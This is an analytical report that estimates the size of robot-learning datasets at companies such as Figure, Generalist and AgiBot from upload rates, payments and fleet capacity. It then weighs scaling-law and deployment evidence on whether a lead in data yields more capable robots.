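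Estimating the total also requires an assumption about how the upload rate changed. Figure had run the app for four months before the August announcement. If daily uploads started at zero and grew by the same amount each day, contributors had sent about 2.6 million hours by then. If uploads doubled every two weeks, the total was only about 900,000 hours, because most of the video arrived near the end. Over the next ten weeks, the published rates imply another 5.2 million hours if the September rate was 35, or 6.1 million if it was 55. Altogether, Figure would have received roughly 6 to 9 million raw hours by early November.

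The number of videos provides a partial check on the advertised upload rates. It rose from 16 million to 37.5 million over those ten weeks, so the new videos would have to average about 15 minutes to match the rates. By the same calculation, the videos from before the announcement averaged at most 10 minutes. People may have started filming longer tasks, or some of the rates may be too high. At 5 minutes each, all 37.5 million videos would total only about 3 million hours.

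Companies may quote a rate that they reach only part of the time. In February 2026, Figure was making a robot every three hours, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026). Running day and night at that rate, the factory would have made more than 2,100 robots by early November, even without the increase that Figure was planning, but Koetsier reports that by then it had made its 1,000th Figure 03. The rate may have been correct during working hours, but multiplying it by 24 hours a day would have produced double the true number. Similarly, 30 minutes of video a second may be the rate on an average day or in a busy hour.

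The November rate is also ambiguous because Figure gets data from 51 outside producers as well as from its own contributors. Koetsier reports that the company's own data now exceeds that of all the outside producers combined. If the 81 minutes include both sources, Index's share could be as low as 41 minutes. If they cover only Index, the outside producers could be adding almost another 81 minutes.

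An upload rate gives an upper limit on the data a company accepts from one source, but the accepted amount may be much smaller. Paid contributors have a reason to submit staged or repeated footage, and Figure employs analysts to look for people who evade its automatic filters. If Figure accepted half the video, it would have about 3 to 4.5 million hours. If it accepted a tenth, it would have 600,000 to 900,000 hours, which is about the estimated size of Generalist's dataset in August.

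A rough total can help outsiders interpret the ratios that Figure prefers to publish. According to 腾讯科技, none of the three household chores used to test Helix 2.5 made up more than 1.90% of the Index training data. If Figure used 500,000 hours of data, 1.90% would still be 9,500 hours of a single chore, almost as much as all the robot data behind π0.

Other ratios can't be scaled up. At Figure's ratio of 373 tasks per 1,000 hours, a million hours would contain 373,000 different tasks, which is implausible because most people do similar chores. The ratio probably describes samples of 1,000 hours, and larger samples would repeat more tasks. An observer therefore can't estimate the size of Index by guessing how many different tasks exist and dividing by that ratio.

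A developer could inflate an estimate based on upload rates by quoting its best hour, counting fraudulent and duplicate uploads, or counting a video again whenever its software reprocesses it. The estimate of raw hours for Index could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two or three. The estimate of accepted hours could be wrong by much more unless Figure publishes the share of uploaded hours it accepts.

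### Dividing payments by pay

If a company discloses how much it has paid people for recordings, dividing that amount by a plausible hourly rate gives an estimate of the hours it bought. Figure had paid Index contributors $15 million by late August 2026 but didn't give the hourly rate, so the table uses a range that includes the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. It also applies these rates to $100 million, the least that Figure planned to spend on data in 2026, according to TBPN Digest.

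| Assumed payment per hour of video | Hours for $15 million | Hours for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 5 million | 33 million |
| $7.25 | 2.1 million | 14 million |
| $15 | 1 million | 6.7 million |
| $25 | 600,000 | 4 million |

The estimate from upload rates was 900,000 to 2.6 million raw hours by the same date. The two methods agree if Figure paid about $6 to $17 per uploaded hour. That range is plausible for an app with users in more than 100 countries, so the payments support the claim that Figure had received roughly a million hours or more.

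The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the range of possible pay is so wide. The methods may also count different hours, since the payments would cover only accepted video if Figure pays only for what it accepts, while the upload rate measures raw video. Part of the $15 million may have bought something other than recordings. 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026) describes an option to book a contributor who comes to do household chores while filming them. If the payments include wages for those visits, Figure may have paid much more for that video than for video people filmed in their own homes. Sign-up bonuses or rewards for recruiting friends would also raise spending without adding video.

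Payment totals can also become outdated quickly. Koetsier's late September article still gave the total as $15 million, almost four weeks after Figure published that number. At the upload rates for August and mid-September, contributors would have added about 1.2 million hours by then. They were presumably paid for those hours, so the article probably repeated the old total. Dividing that total by the September user count would underestimate what each person earned.

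Figure doesn't say how its 12-month commitment of more than $1 billion divides between data and computing. At $10 an hour, a tenth of $1 billion would buy 10 million hours of data, and half would buy 50 million. Computing could take most of the money, because 腾讯科技 separately reports that Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for training Helix.

Comparing spending with a company's claims can still reveal inconsistencies. At $10 an hour, a year of uploads at November's rate would cost about $426 million, which Figure could pay from a budget of $1 billion. Figure also says it is "on a path to 100x", but doesn't state exactly what will grow. If it means 100 times August's upload rate, a year of uploads would come to about 1.6 billion hours. The entire $1 billion would then pay only 63 cents an hour, with nothing left for computing. Figure would have to spend much more, pay far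 less per hour or reach that rate only briefly during the year.

For data from paid contributors, dividing the total spending by the lowest plausible pay rate gives an upper limit on the amount of data. If all the money went on recordings, dividing by the highest plausible rate gives a lower limit. With the pay rates in the table, the upper limit is eight times the lower one. Finding out what contributors in several countries earn could narrow the range considerably. The method misses recordings that cost the company nothing extra, such as those from robots already working for customers.

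A developer can inflate a spending estimate by announcing commitments instead of payments or by combining data costs with computing and staff costs. High spending can also reflect inefficiency, since a company that pays twice as much per hour of data gets half as much data for the same money.

### Counting robots and shifts

Teleoperation data require a robot and an operator, so the size of a collection center limits how much it can produce. The number of accepted hours in a year is

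robots × opening hours per day × days × usable share

AgiBot's researchers described its data collection center in Shanghai as covering more than 4,000 square meters and having about 100 robots. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the center operated 17 hours a day. If it opened 300 days a year, the robots would be available for a combined 510,000 hours a year.

The usable share depends on how often a robot is working and has an operator, how much of that time goes to resetting the scene between attempts and practicing new tasks, and what share of the recordings the company rejects. AgiBot hasn't published these figures, so the percentages below are assumptions chosen to show how much these factors matter.

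| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours when the robot works and has an operator | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of that time spent recording | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Recordings accepted for training | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Usable share | 9% | 28% | 57% |
| Accepted hours a year | 46,000 | 143,000 | 289,000 |

None of the assumptions is extreme, yet the highest result is more than six times the lowest. Reset time is especially important. If a demonstration lasts 17 seconds, as in DROID, and resetting the objects takes another 17, the robot records for at most half the time. With Hugging Face's 83-second shirt demonstrations, the same reset would take only 17% of the time. A center that records long tasks can therefore produce more hours of data than an identical one that records short tasks.

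AgiBot's released dataset contains 2,976 hours. In theory, 100 robots working 17 hours a day could record that much in less than two days. AgiBot may have kept most of its recordings private, and the center may not have operated at full size for long before the release. But an outsider who assumed the dataset contained a year's output would have overestimated its size by a factor of 15, even using the lowest percentages in the table.

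Counting operators can be just as misleading. DROID's 350 hours came from 50 people over 12 months, an average of seven hours each. Fifty full-time employees could record that much in a couple of weeks. The number of operators is useful only if an observer also knows how much of their time they spend recording.

For human-captured data, the estimate can use the number of recording devices instead of the number of robots. In November 2025, Generalist had thousands of data collection devices and robots, and was collecting 10,000 hours a week. If it had 2,000 wearable devices, each would have needed to record only five hours a week, so the claimed rate was well within its capacity. At 20 hours a week each, those devices could have recorded 40,000 hours a week. If Generalist had reached that pace in April 2026, it would have had about 1.2 million hours by August. That is much higher than the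 extrapolated total, so a shortage of devices probably didn't limit Generalist's growth. It isn't a firm upper limit, because Generalist may have had far more than 2,000 devices.

Capacity gives an upper limit only for data that a company collects with equipment outsiders can count. Figure's data-collection robots are hard to count because the company also needs robots for testing, demonstrations and customers, and it hasn't said how many collect data. A thousand robots working eight hours a day for 250 days would be available for 2 million hours, or about 560,000 accepted hours at the middle usable share. If only 50 robots collected data, the estimate would drop to 28,000 accepted hours.

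A developer could inflate outside estimates of how much data it can collect by filming a hall full of robots that are usually idle, or by announcing how many robots it has ordered instead of how many it operates. The best protection is evidence of output, such as a released dataset with dates. Without such evidence, the number of robots gives only an upper limit on how much data the company could have recorded, and the real amount is probably much smaller.

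### Job advertisements, app downloads and supplier contracts

Some public evidence is too indirect to produce an estimate but can still improve one. Job advertisements for robot operators, for example, may list hourly pay, which helps in estimating spending, or the length and number of shifts, which helps in estimating capacity. Advertisements in a new city may also be the first sign of a new collection center.

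The number of advertisements is less informative. A company may hire 50 people through a single advertisement. Repeated advertisements for the same site could mean that the workforce is growing or that the company is struggling to replace operators who leave. An advertisement also shows only that the company wanted to hire, and its plans may have changed before anyone recorded any data.

App downloads overstate the number of contributors. Index had 264,000 downloads by late August but only 44,000 weekly active users, and the download total never falls, even if most people stop using the app. Outsiders can partly check downloads, unlike the other figures for Index, because Google Play displays an approximate number of installations for each app. If Figure claimed millions of Android users, a count of 100,000 installations would contradict it. But observers still wouldn't know how much anyone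 had filmed, even if the numbers matched.

Contracts with suppliers can reveal sources of data that the other methods miss. Generalist's GEN-0 announcement compares eight datasets collected with outside partners it calls A, B and C, so an estimate based only on Generalist's own employees would be too low. The same applies to Figure, which has 51 outside producers. It still gets an unknown amount of data from outside, even though it complained about vendors in August.

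Partnerships can also suggest much more data than they produce. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes an agreement with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. That number only shows where Figure might be able to record. Recording one hour in every home would produce 100,000 hours, and recording ten would produce a million, but Figure needs residents' permission and people to do the filming. The announcement of Index a year later doesn't mention Brookfield. An observer shouldn't count any hours from such an agreement until there is evidence of recordings.

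Whether purchased data gives a company a data advantage, meaning a lead in training data that yields better robots and that rivals can't quickly match, depends partly on the supplier contract, because a supplier may sell the same recordings to several developers. If two companies each bought the same 100,000 hours, both could truthfully add them to their totals, but neither would gain a lead over the other. Figure describes Index as exclusive, so its rivals would have to collect or buy similar data elsewhere. An observer should look for evidence of exclusive rights before counting purchased hours as part of a company's lead.

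## Whether more training data means more capable robots

Figure and Generalist are investing heavily in data because they expect it to give them better robots. If they are right, an outsider could use estimates of dataset size to predict which company will lead. That prediction depends on four premises:

- One developer has more data than its rivals.
- Each hour of its data is as useful as an hour of theirs.
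- Robots improve predictably as developers train them on more data.
- Rivals can't catch up soon.

Published totals and collection rates moderately support the first premise. Some developers clearly have far more recorded hours than others, though Figure and Generalist may have a similar number of hours accepted for training. The other three premises need different evidence.

### What a data lead is worth

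A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. For data, the usual form is

error ∝ D^(−α)

where D is the amount of data and the exponent α sets how steeply the error falls. A developer with ten times a rival's data, and no other advantage, would have 10^(−α) times the rival's error. That is 0.79 if α is 0.1 and 0.50 if α is 0.3.

| Data lead | Cut in error at α = 0.1 | Cut in error at α = 0.3 |
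|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7% | 19% |
| 10 times | 21% | 50% |
| 50 times | 32% | 69% |
| 100 times | 37% | 75% |

If the rival's robot fails on 20% of attempts, the robot trained on ten times the data would fail on about 16% in the first case and 10% in the second. Reliably telling a 16% failure rate from a 20% one would take about 1,400 trials per robot, so the effect of a tenfold data lead could fail to show up in any test that developers normally run.

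The law also implies diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 hours to 100,000 cuts the error by the same percentage as going from 100,000 to a million, but the second step requires ten times as much additional data.

### Fitted scaling laws

Researchers and companies have fitted scaling laws to two kinds of error. One is action error, the gap between the movements a model predicts and those in recordings it has not trained on. The other is the failure rate on real or simulated tasks. Action error is popular because measuring it doesn't require a robot, although customers care about the failure rate.

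Generalist trained versions of GEN-0 on different amounts of data, fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks, and found that action error followed a power law. It published the formula but not the value of the exponent α, so outsiders can't calculate how much a tenfold lead in data would reduce the error. Generalist also reports that success rates on real robots rose with more data in blind tests, but it didn't fit a law to those results. The benefit of more data also depended on model size, as models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve.

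Figure's law also predicts action error. The company trained four models on one, two, four and eight units of Index data and kept the model size and fine-tuning the same. According to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), Figure used the first three results to predict the fourth, and missed by 0.54% of the range that the errors covered. The forecast was accurate, but it extended only one doubling beyond the data used to make it. 腾讯科技 notes that the experiment varied only the amount of data, so it doesn't show that larger models would do better.

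Nvidia's *EgoScale* reports action error and robot performance for the same models, which is more useful. The researchers trained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video, then fine-tuned each model on robot demonstrations of five tasks. The average score for task completion, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. Action error fitted the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

where the paper defines D as the number of hours. Read literally, the formula gives a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared differences. The paper probably means thousands of hours. The error would then fall from 0.024 to 0.015, or by 37%, and reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the curve would have to flatten before that.

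Robot performance improved faster than action error in this study. If the shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law, its exponent would be about 0.29, compared with 0.16 for action error. An outsider who used a company's action-error curve to forecast task success could therefore be far off, even when both improve together.

*EgoScale* found a strong correlation between action error and robot performance, whereas the study of six robot policies that Gao and colleagues cite found a weak one. The results may be compatible. *EgoScale* changed only the amount of data, which probably affected both measures, but policies that differ in design can have similar action errors and very different success rates. Gao and colleagues conclude that research has not yet established universal exponents or a reliable link between action error and success.

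Other recent studies also found that more data helps, at least up to several thousand hours. *IronMind* (2026) reports that error on held-out recordings fell by 0.058 for each tenfold increase in data between 250 and 10,000 hours, with no sign of leveling off. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports that real robots' success rate in unfamiliar conditions rose by nearly the same amount each time the data grew by the same factor, from 200 to 3,000 hours of robot recordings.

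*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on failure rates. Sartor and Thompson screened 327 papers and fitted a separate power law, relating failure rate to data, to each experiment with at least three amounts of training data. The average exponent across 131 experiments was 0.276. It was 0.389 for tasks like those in training and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones. With those exponents, a tenfold lead in data would cut failures by 59% on familiar tasks and 30% on unfamiliar ones.

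These averages are probably too optimistic. Sartor and Thompson left out the 13% of experiments whose exponents fell outside the range from 0 to 1, and some of those presumably showed no benefit from more data. Researchers are also less likely to publish an experiment in which more data didn't help. Most of the experiments measured data by the number of demonstrations and covered only about a tenfold range, so the exponents may not apply to hundreds of thousands of hours of broad training.

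The precision a task requires can also limit what more data achieves. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that when robots inserted a peg, stacked blocks and rolled a ball, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations. But the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate grew faster and faster as the required precision became finer, and approached infinity at a limit that depended on the system. A company with a huge dataset but imprecise hardware might still fail at inserting cables.

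| Law | Data varied | What it predicts | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | Human-captured data, up to 270,000 hours | Action error | Power law, exponent not stated |
| Helix 2.5 | Human video, over an eightfold range | Action error | Smooth decline with each doubling |
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | Action error | Falls by about 0.002 per doubling |
| *IronMind* | 250 to 10,000 hours | Error on held-out recordings | Falls by 0.058 per tenfold increase |
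| *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* | 200 to 3,000 robot hours | Task success | Rises steadily with each doubling |
| Sartor and Thompson | Mostly demonstrations | Task failure | Average exponent of 0.276 |
| *The Curse of Precision* | Demonstrations | Task failure | Power law, with a limit on precision |

The third premise therefore holds in a weak form. More data usually helps, and a developer can often forecast its own action error. Nobody has shown that an outsider can use a lead in hours of training data to forecast a lead in success rates.

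### Hours from people and hours from robots

An observer who wants to compare a dataset from robots with one from people needs an exchange rate. Let R be the number of robot hours, H the number of human hours, and k the number of robot hours that one human hour is worth. The effective amount of data is

R + kH

A developer with 10,000 robot hours and 500,000 human hours has the equivalent of 15,000 robot hours if k is 0.01, but 110,000 if k is 0.2. A rival with 50,000 robot hours and no human data would have over three times as much effective data in the first case and less than half as much in the second.

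Researchers could measure k by training the same model on different mixtures and finding which ones produce equal success. The evidence so far suggests that k varies. *UniWAM* (2026) compared models trained on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data with models trained on the same robot data plus an equal amount of human video. With the smaller datasets, adding human video made performance worse, so k was negative.

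Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that the value of human video depends on the robot data a model has already been trained on. They recorded people doing four tasks for three to five hours each, then fine-tuned π0.5 on this video and robot recordings of related tasks. The human video showed something the robot recordings lacked, such as a new home or a rule for sorting eggs by color. Adding the human video raised success at tidying a spice rack from 32% to 71% and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The share of eggs sorted correctly rose from 57% to 78%.

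The gains appeared only after the model had trained on robot data from a wide enough range of places, tasks and robots. They also varied by task. Human video was nearly as useful as the same amount of data from the test robot for the eggs and the dresser, so k was close to 1, but it was much less useful for clearing a table. These values of k would be too high for a general dataset like Index, because the people in the experiment had demonstrated exactly what the robot needed to learn.

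The value of human video also depends on the software that processes it. *EgoScale* tested training on wrist movements alone, without the fingers. The robot did poorly on all the tasks, and often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon. A company could therefore raise k by extracting more information from recordings it already has.

Adding a little robot data can have a similar effect. After training on human video, the *EgoScale* model received another 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings of similar tabletop tasks. It then folded shirts with 88% success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Models missing either the broad human training or the smaller matched dataset failed this test. A sum such as R + kH can't represent this result, because each kind of data made the other more useful.

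Outsiders should therefore be cautious about the second premise, because they don't know k for any company's data. GEN-1's 50-fold lead in human hours over π0's robot hours, for example, disappears if k is 0.02. Generalist's results make a very low k less likely for its own data, since the company trained GEN-1's base model without robot recordings. But its contributors wore devices that recorded their hand movements, and ordinary video may be worth less.

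### Helix 2.5 in 30 homes

Figure's test of Helix 2.5 is the largest public experiment on whether human-captured data helps a robot in unfamiliar homes. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean account of Figure's report, gives the counts for each chore. The test compared two versions of the model with the same design, settings and task demonstrations. One had first trained on Index, while the other started from random parameters. Each version attempted each chore 140 times.

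| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index | 95% interval with Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) | 54% to 70% |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) | 32% to 48% |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, with the duvet flat | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) | 59% to 74% |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | 52% to 61% |

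Figure's text gives the success rate without Index as 9%, but its chart shows 35 successes in 420 trials, or 8.3%. The difference hardly matters to the conclusion, though it affects the advertised improvement. 爱范儿 repeats a figure of 522%, which matches a rise from 9% to 56%, while the trial counts give an increase of 577%.

The interval from 52% to 61% is accurate only if the trials were independent. They probably weren't, because Figure ran an average of 14 trials in each home, and a cramped bedroom or a slippery table would affect several of them. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same home, the interval would widen to about 49% to 63%, which is still far above the success rate without Index, so chance can't explain the improvement.

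When announcing the test, Adcock (2026) wrote that the robots were doing tasks "without any new training". Figure used "zero-shot" to mean that the homes and objects were new, but it had already fine-tuned a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each chore on demonstrations recorded elsewhere. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the test toys, towels and bedding were absent from those demonstrations, but Index could still contain the same mass-produced towels.

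The strict scoring makes the robot look less capable at individual steps than it was. If it handled each of 14 toys independently, a 40% chance of collecting them all would mean about a 94% chance for each toy. By the same reasoning, 62% for four towels means about 89% for each towel. Tony Zhao, who heads the rival company Sunday Robotics, said the robot still failed almost half the time. According to 极客公园, Sunday's own robot had folded a single garment successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, still well above 62%, though the two companies used different garments and conditions.

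Nikolai Ensslen, a robotics entrepreneur, went further and argued that the results show imitation learning can't generalize. By Ensslen's definition, a robot generalizes only if it works every time in a new place. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but it doesn't distinguish between 8% and 56%. Helix 2.5 clearly transferred some of what it had learned to new homes, but not reliably enough for a customer to let it do chores unsupervised.

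The experiment is limited as evidence for a data advantage because it compares training on Index with no broad training at all. It doesn't show how much success would rise if Figure doubled Index. The four-model experiment did vary the amount of data, but Figure reported its results as action error rather than success. The comparison also doesn't show that Index is better than other broad data. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model that already related images to text, and Figure didn't test a model that started this way with the same task data in all 30 homes.

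### GEN-1's gains over GEN-0

Generalist reports a striking improvement between two models. The average success rate was 19% without broad training, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. These averages match the three tasks for which Generalist gives separate results:

| Task | Without broad training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
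| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that broad training helps, because Generalist compared GEN-0 with a version of the same model that lacked this training. As with Helix 2.5, though, the comparison is between a large dataset and none.

The rise from 64% to 99% is much weaker evidence for the effect of data, because Generalist also used more computing power, improved the training methods, let the robot learn from its own attempts, added human guidance and changed how the model runs on the robot. Under a scaling law, the additional data likely explains little of the improvement. Generalist's published data total grew by a factor of about 1.85 between the models, while the failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. Data alone could explain that drop only if the exponent α were nearly 6. With the exponent of 0.389 that Sartor and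 Thompson found for familiar tasks, the failure rate would have fallen only to about 28%.

The same problem affects GEN-1.5. Generalist shows the model's action error still falling after more than eight months of training, but attributes the improvement to more data, more computing and several changes to the model's design. The curve shows that Generalist keeps improving its model, but it can't show what a rival with the same methods and half the data would achieve.

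### What each kind of data contributed to π0.5

Physical Intelligence ran a more informative kind of experiment, called an ablation, in which researchers remove one ingredient and measure the effect. Its announcement of *π0.5* (2025) describes versions of the model that each lacked one source of data. In the tests, wheeled robots with two arms had to move named objects to the right place in unfamiliar rooms.

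| Training data | Success with familiar types of object | Success with unfamiliar types of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from stationary robots in many homes | 57% | 31% |

Removing the recordings that stationary robots made in many homes lowered scores the most, even though the test robots could drive around. Web data made almost no difference with familiar types of objects but added 20 percentage points with unfamiliar ones, probably because it helped the model recognize what the instruction referred to. The full model scored higher on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones, which suggests that the two sets differed in difficulty, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons between columns.

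The 400 hours that Physical Intelligence reported for its wheeled robots therefore leave out the data that made the largest difference in this test.

The accompanying paper, *π0.5* (2025), also tests whether more varied data helps when the amount stays the same. The researchers fine-tuned models on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, but gave each model the same number of training examples. Performance in new homes generally improved with the number of locations. With all 104, the model did about as well as one that had trained on the test homes.

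### Whether rivals can catch up

The π0.5 result supports a common objection to the data-advantage argument, that diversity matters more than volume. The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* describes a study by Fanqi Lin and colleagues with more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials. Performance improved roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same setting eventually added little. Using this finding, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to reach about 90% success on two tasks in new places, according to Gao and colleagues. A small company that wants to sell a robot for one job may therefore never need a million hours of data.

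Generalist agrees that quality and diversity matter more than volume. It trained models on eight datasets from different partners and collection methods. On tests of dexterity, the model trained on the worst dataset had an action error 4.6% higher than the model trained on the best. A developer would need 57% more data to make up that difference if α is 0.1, and about 16% more if α is 0.3. Generalist doesn't give the size of each dataset, so volume may explain part of the gap. In one case, combining two kinds of data from the same partner led to a higher action error than using either kind alone.

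The main reply is that collecting more data usually adds diversity too. Figure argues that each new contributor to Index brings a new home and new habits. That is plausible, but Index isn't obviously more varied per hour than smaller datasets. Per 1,000 hours, *EgoScale* has about 470 scenes and 2,070 objects, compared with 116 environments and 1,146 objects for Index, although the two groups may define these terms differently. Figure's advantage in diversity probably comes from Index's total size.

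Better algorithms can also replace data. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data. A rival that made a similar improvement in broad training could cancel a tenfold data lead. General-purpose language models might also reduce the need for robot data, since in RoboColosseum's blind comparisons they got further than robot foundation models more often than the reverse. The data leader could adopt the same methods and regain its lead, but methods take time to spread, and a company that keeps finding them first could stay ahead with less data.

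Open datasets mostly help companies with little data. Suppose one company has 10,000 hours and another has 1,000. If both add the same 20,000 open hours, the larger company's lead shrinks from 10 times to 1.4 times. If they instead start with 700,000 and 70,000 hours, it shrinks only to 8 times. Large developers also benefit from public data. Physical Intelligence, for example, used the open collection Open X-Embodiment in training π0.5.

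A rival could also buy data. Figure's complaints about vendors suggest that money alone couldn't buy a comparable dataset at the time, though Figure has an interest in making Index sound hard to copy. Figure and Generalist both use outside suppliers, so suppliers seem able to provide useful data, but perhaps not yet at the scale of Index.

Figure's progress is the best evidence that a lead in data may not last. In roughly six months, its app probably collected enough video to match the estimated 700,000 hours Generalist had in August, even if Figure accepted only a tenth of what the app collected. At $10 an hour, 700,000 hours would cost $7 million, or $70 million if Figure paid for ten hours to get each usable one. Even $70 million, though a lot for a university, is a small sum for a company that raised over $1 billion.

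A large dataset is therefore weak protection against a well-funded rival. A company may be better protected if it can keep collecting useful data cheaply, because a rival has to recruit contributors, detect fraud and learn which recordings help. The fourth premise is plausible for small companies but doubtful for the largest ones.

### How much data general robots need

A data lead would matter less if several companies soon had enough data for a general-purpose robot. Estimates of how much is enough differ enormously, mainly because they are based on different assumptions.

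Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a "100,000-year data gap". The number is based on how long a person would take to read the text used to train a large language model. For example, 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, which would take someone about 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break. One hundred thousand years is 876 million hours.

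This comparison assumes that a robot learns about as much from an hour of robot data as a language model learns from an hour of reading, and there is no strong reason to expect that. A robot records many images and joint positions every second, but successive images are nearly identical. Robot models can also start from models already trained on images and text, so they don't have to learn everything from physical data. Goldberg's number illustrates well how small robot datasets are, but it is a poor target for data collection.

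AgiBot's figure is 100 million hours, about a ninth of Goldberg's. How long it would take to collect that much depends on whether the hours come from robots or people. A center with 100 robots producing 143,000 accepted hours a year, a mid-range estimate for AgiBot's Shanghai site, would need 700 years. If raw human video counted, Index would get there in less than two and a half years at November's upload rate.

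An estimate based on a scaling law depends heavily on the shape of the curve, even if it seems more principled. In *EgoScale*, the completion score rose by 0.41 between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. If it kept rising by the same amount with each doubling of the data, it would reach 0.99 at about 155,000 hours. If the shortfall followed a power law instead, reaching 0.99 would take about 1.9 billion hours. Both curves pass through the same two results. *EgoScale* sensibly declines to extrapolate beyond its data.

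Smaller extrapolations are more useful because a company could soon test them. Figure says it is on a path to 100 times its current scale. If it trained a future Helix on 100 times as much accepted data and changed nothing else, the exponents from Sartor and Thompson would predict the following results for the same three chores:

| Exponent | Source of the exponent | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
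| 0.155 | Unfamiliar tasks | 79% |
| 0.276 | All experiments | 88% |
| 0.389 | Familiar tasks | 93% |

The range is wide partly because Helix 2.5 did familiar chores in unfamiliar homes. 爱范儿 suggests that a success rate of 80% to 90% on 10 to 12 chores would make limited trials in homes more attractive, so the lower end of the range might be enough to start such trials. None of the predictions comes close to 99%. At an exponent of 0.276, Figure would need about 900,000 times its current data to reach that rate, so it would almost certainly also have to improve its methods or hardware.

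## Evidence from robots at work

Robots working in factories, warehouses and laundries provide evidence that a developer's own tests can't. A job can last months, long enough for parts to wear out, while a test lasts hours. The customer also decides what the robot has to handle. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando gives the example of a hospital delivery robot that can drive down a corridor but still fails because deliveries also depend on elevators, staff routines and the hospital's computer systems.

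Deployments can also mislead, because developers look for jobs their robots can already do and customers can arrange a site around the robot. People may do part of the work out of sight. Ando describes systems that look reliable only because an engineer keeps restarting them or an operator rewrites the instructions after each failure. If the robot is a specialized machine, its success is better evidence that one job can be automated than that a general-purpose model is capable.

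### Grading the signs

Companies announce many kinds of commercial progress. The table ranks six of them from weakest to strongest.

| Sign | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Announced partnership | Two companies are willing to be named together | Whether any robot has arrived |
| Order | A buyer expects to want robots | Whether the buyer can cancel |
| Shipment | Robots have left the factory | Whether anyone uses them, and for what |
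| Paid pilot | A customer will pay to try the robot | Whether the robot is worth its full price |
| Repeat purchase | A customer who has used the robot wants more | How much human help it needs |
| Continuous work with published interventions | How long the robot works and how often people step in | How it would do at another site |

A repeat purchase is stronger evidence than a pilot because the customer has seen failures that outsiders haven't. It counts for less if the customer has invested in the robot company or got a large discount. The ranking is only a guide, since a binding order from a company that already runs 100 of the robots is better evidence than a one-week paid pilot.

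### Who buys humanoids

Shipment totals are easy to misread because many early buyers want to study robots or display them. *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年* (董, 2026) reports that a local official told a Shanghai forum that AgiBot had produced its 15,000th robot by the end of June. That is good evidence of manufacturing capacity, but it doesn't show how many of the robots do useful work.

Documents that companies file to sell shares are more informative, because they usually break down revenue and companies can face penalties for false statements in them. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Its prospectus for a Shanghai listing attributes roughly three-quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of that year to research and education. These sales therefore show strong demand for a cheap research robot, but they provide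 much less evidence about whether humanoids can replace factory workers.

Stock exchange announcements can also identify individual buyers. UBTech, which is listed in Hong Kong, has announced humanoid orders from data-collection centers in China. These orders are better evidence about the supply of training data than about robots' usefulness to employers.

Sales to shareholders and affiliated companies are also worth checking in a filing, because they may not reflect outside demand. If unpaid customer bills grow much faster than revenue, customers may be slow to accept the robots they ordered.

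### What staffing reveals

Companies that rarely publish failure rates sometimes mention how many robots one remote operator looks after. This number limits how often the robots can need help. Suppose an operator attends N robots, each robot needs r rescues per hour and each rescue takes m minutes. The operator has only 60 minutes in an hour, so

N × r × m ≤ 60

With 10 robots and 2 minutes per rescue, r can't be more than 3 rescues per robot per hour, so the average robot must work at least 20 minutes between rescues. If it packs 150 items an hour, it needs rescuing on at most 2% of them.

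| Robots per operator | Most rescues per robot per hour, operator always busy | Most rescues per robot per hour, operator busy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The last column is more realistic, because robots don't take turns to fail. If calls for help arrive at random and every rescue takes the same time, the average wait before a rescue starts is about

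m × b / (2(1 − b))

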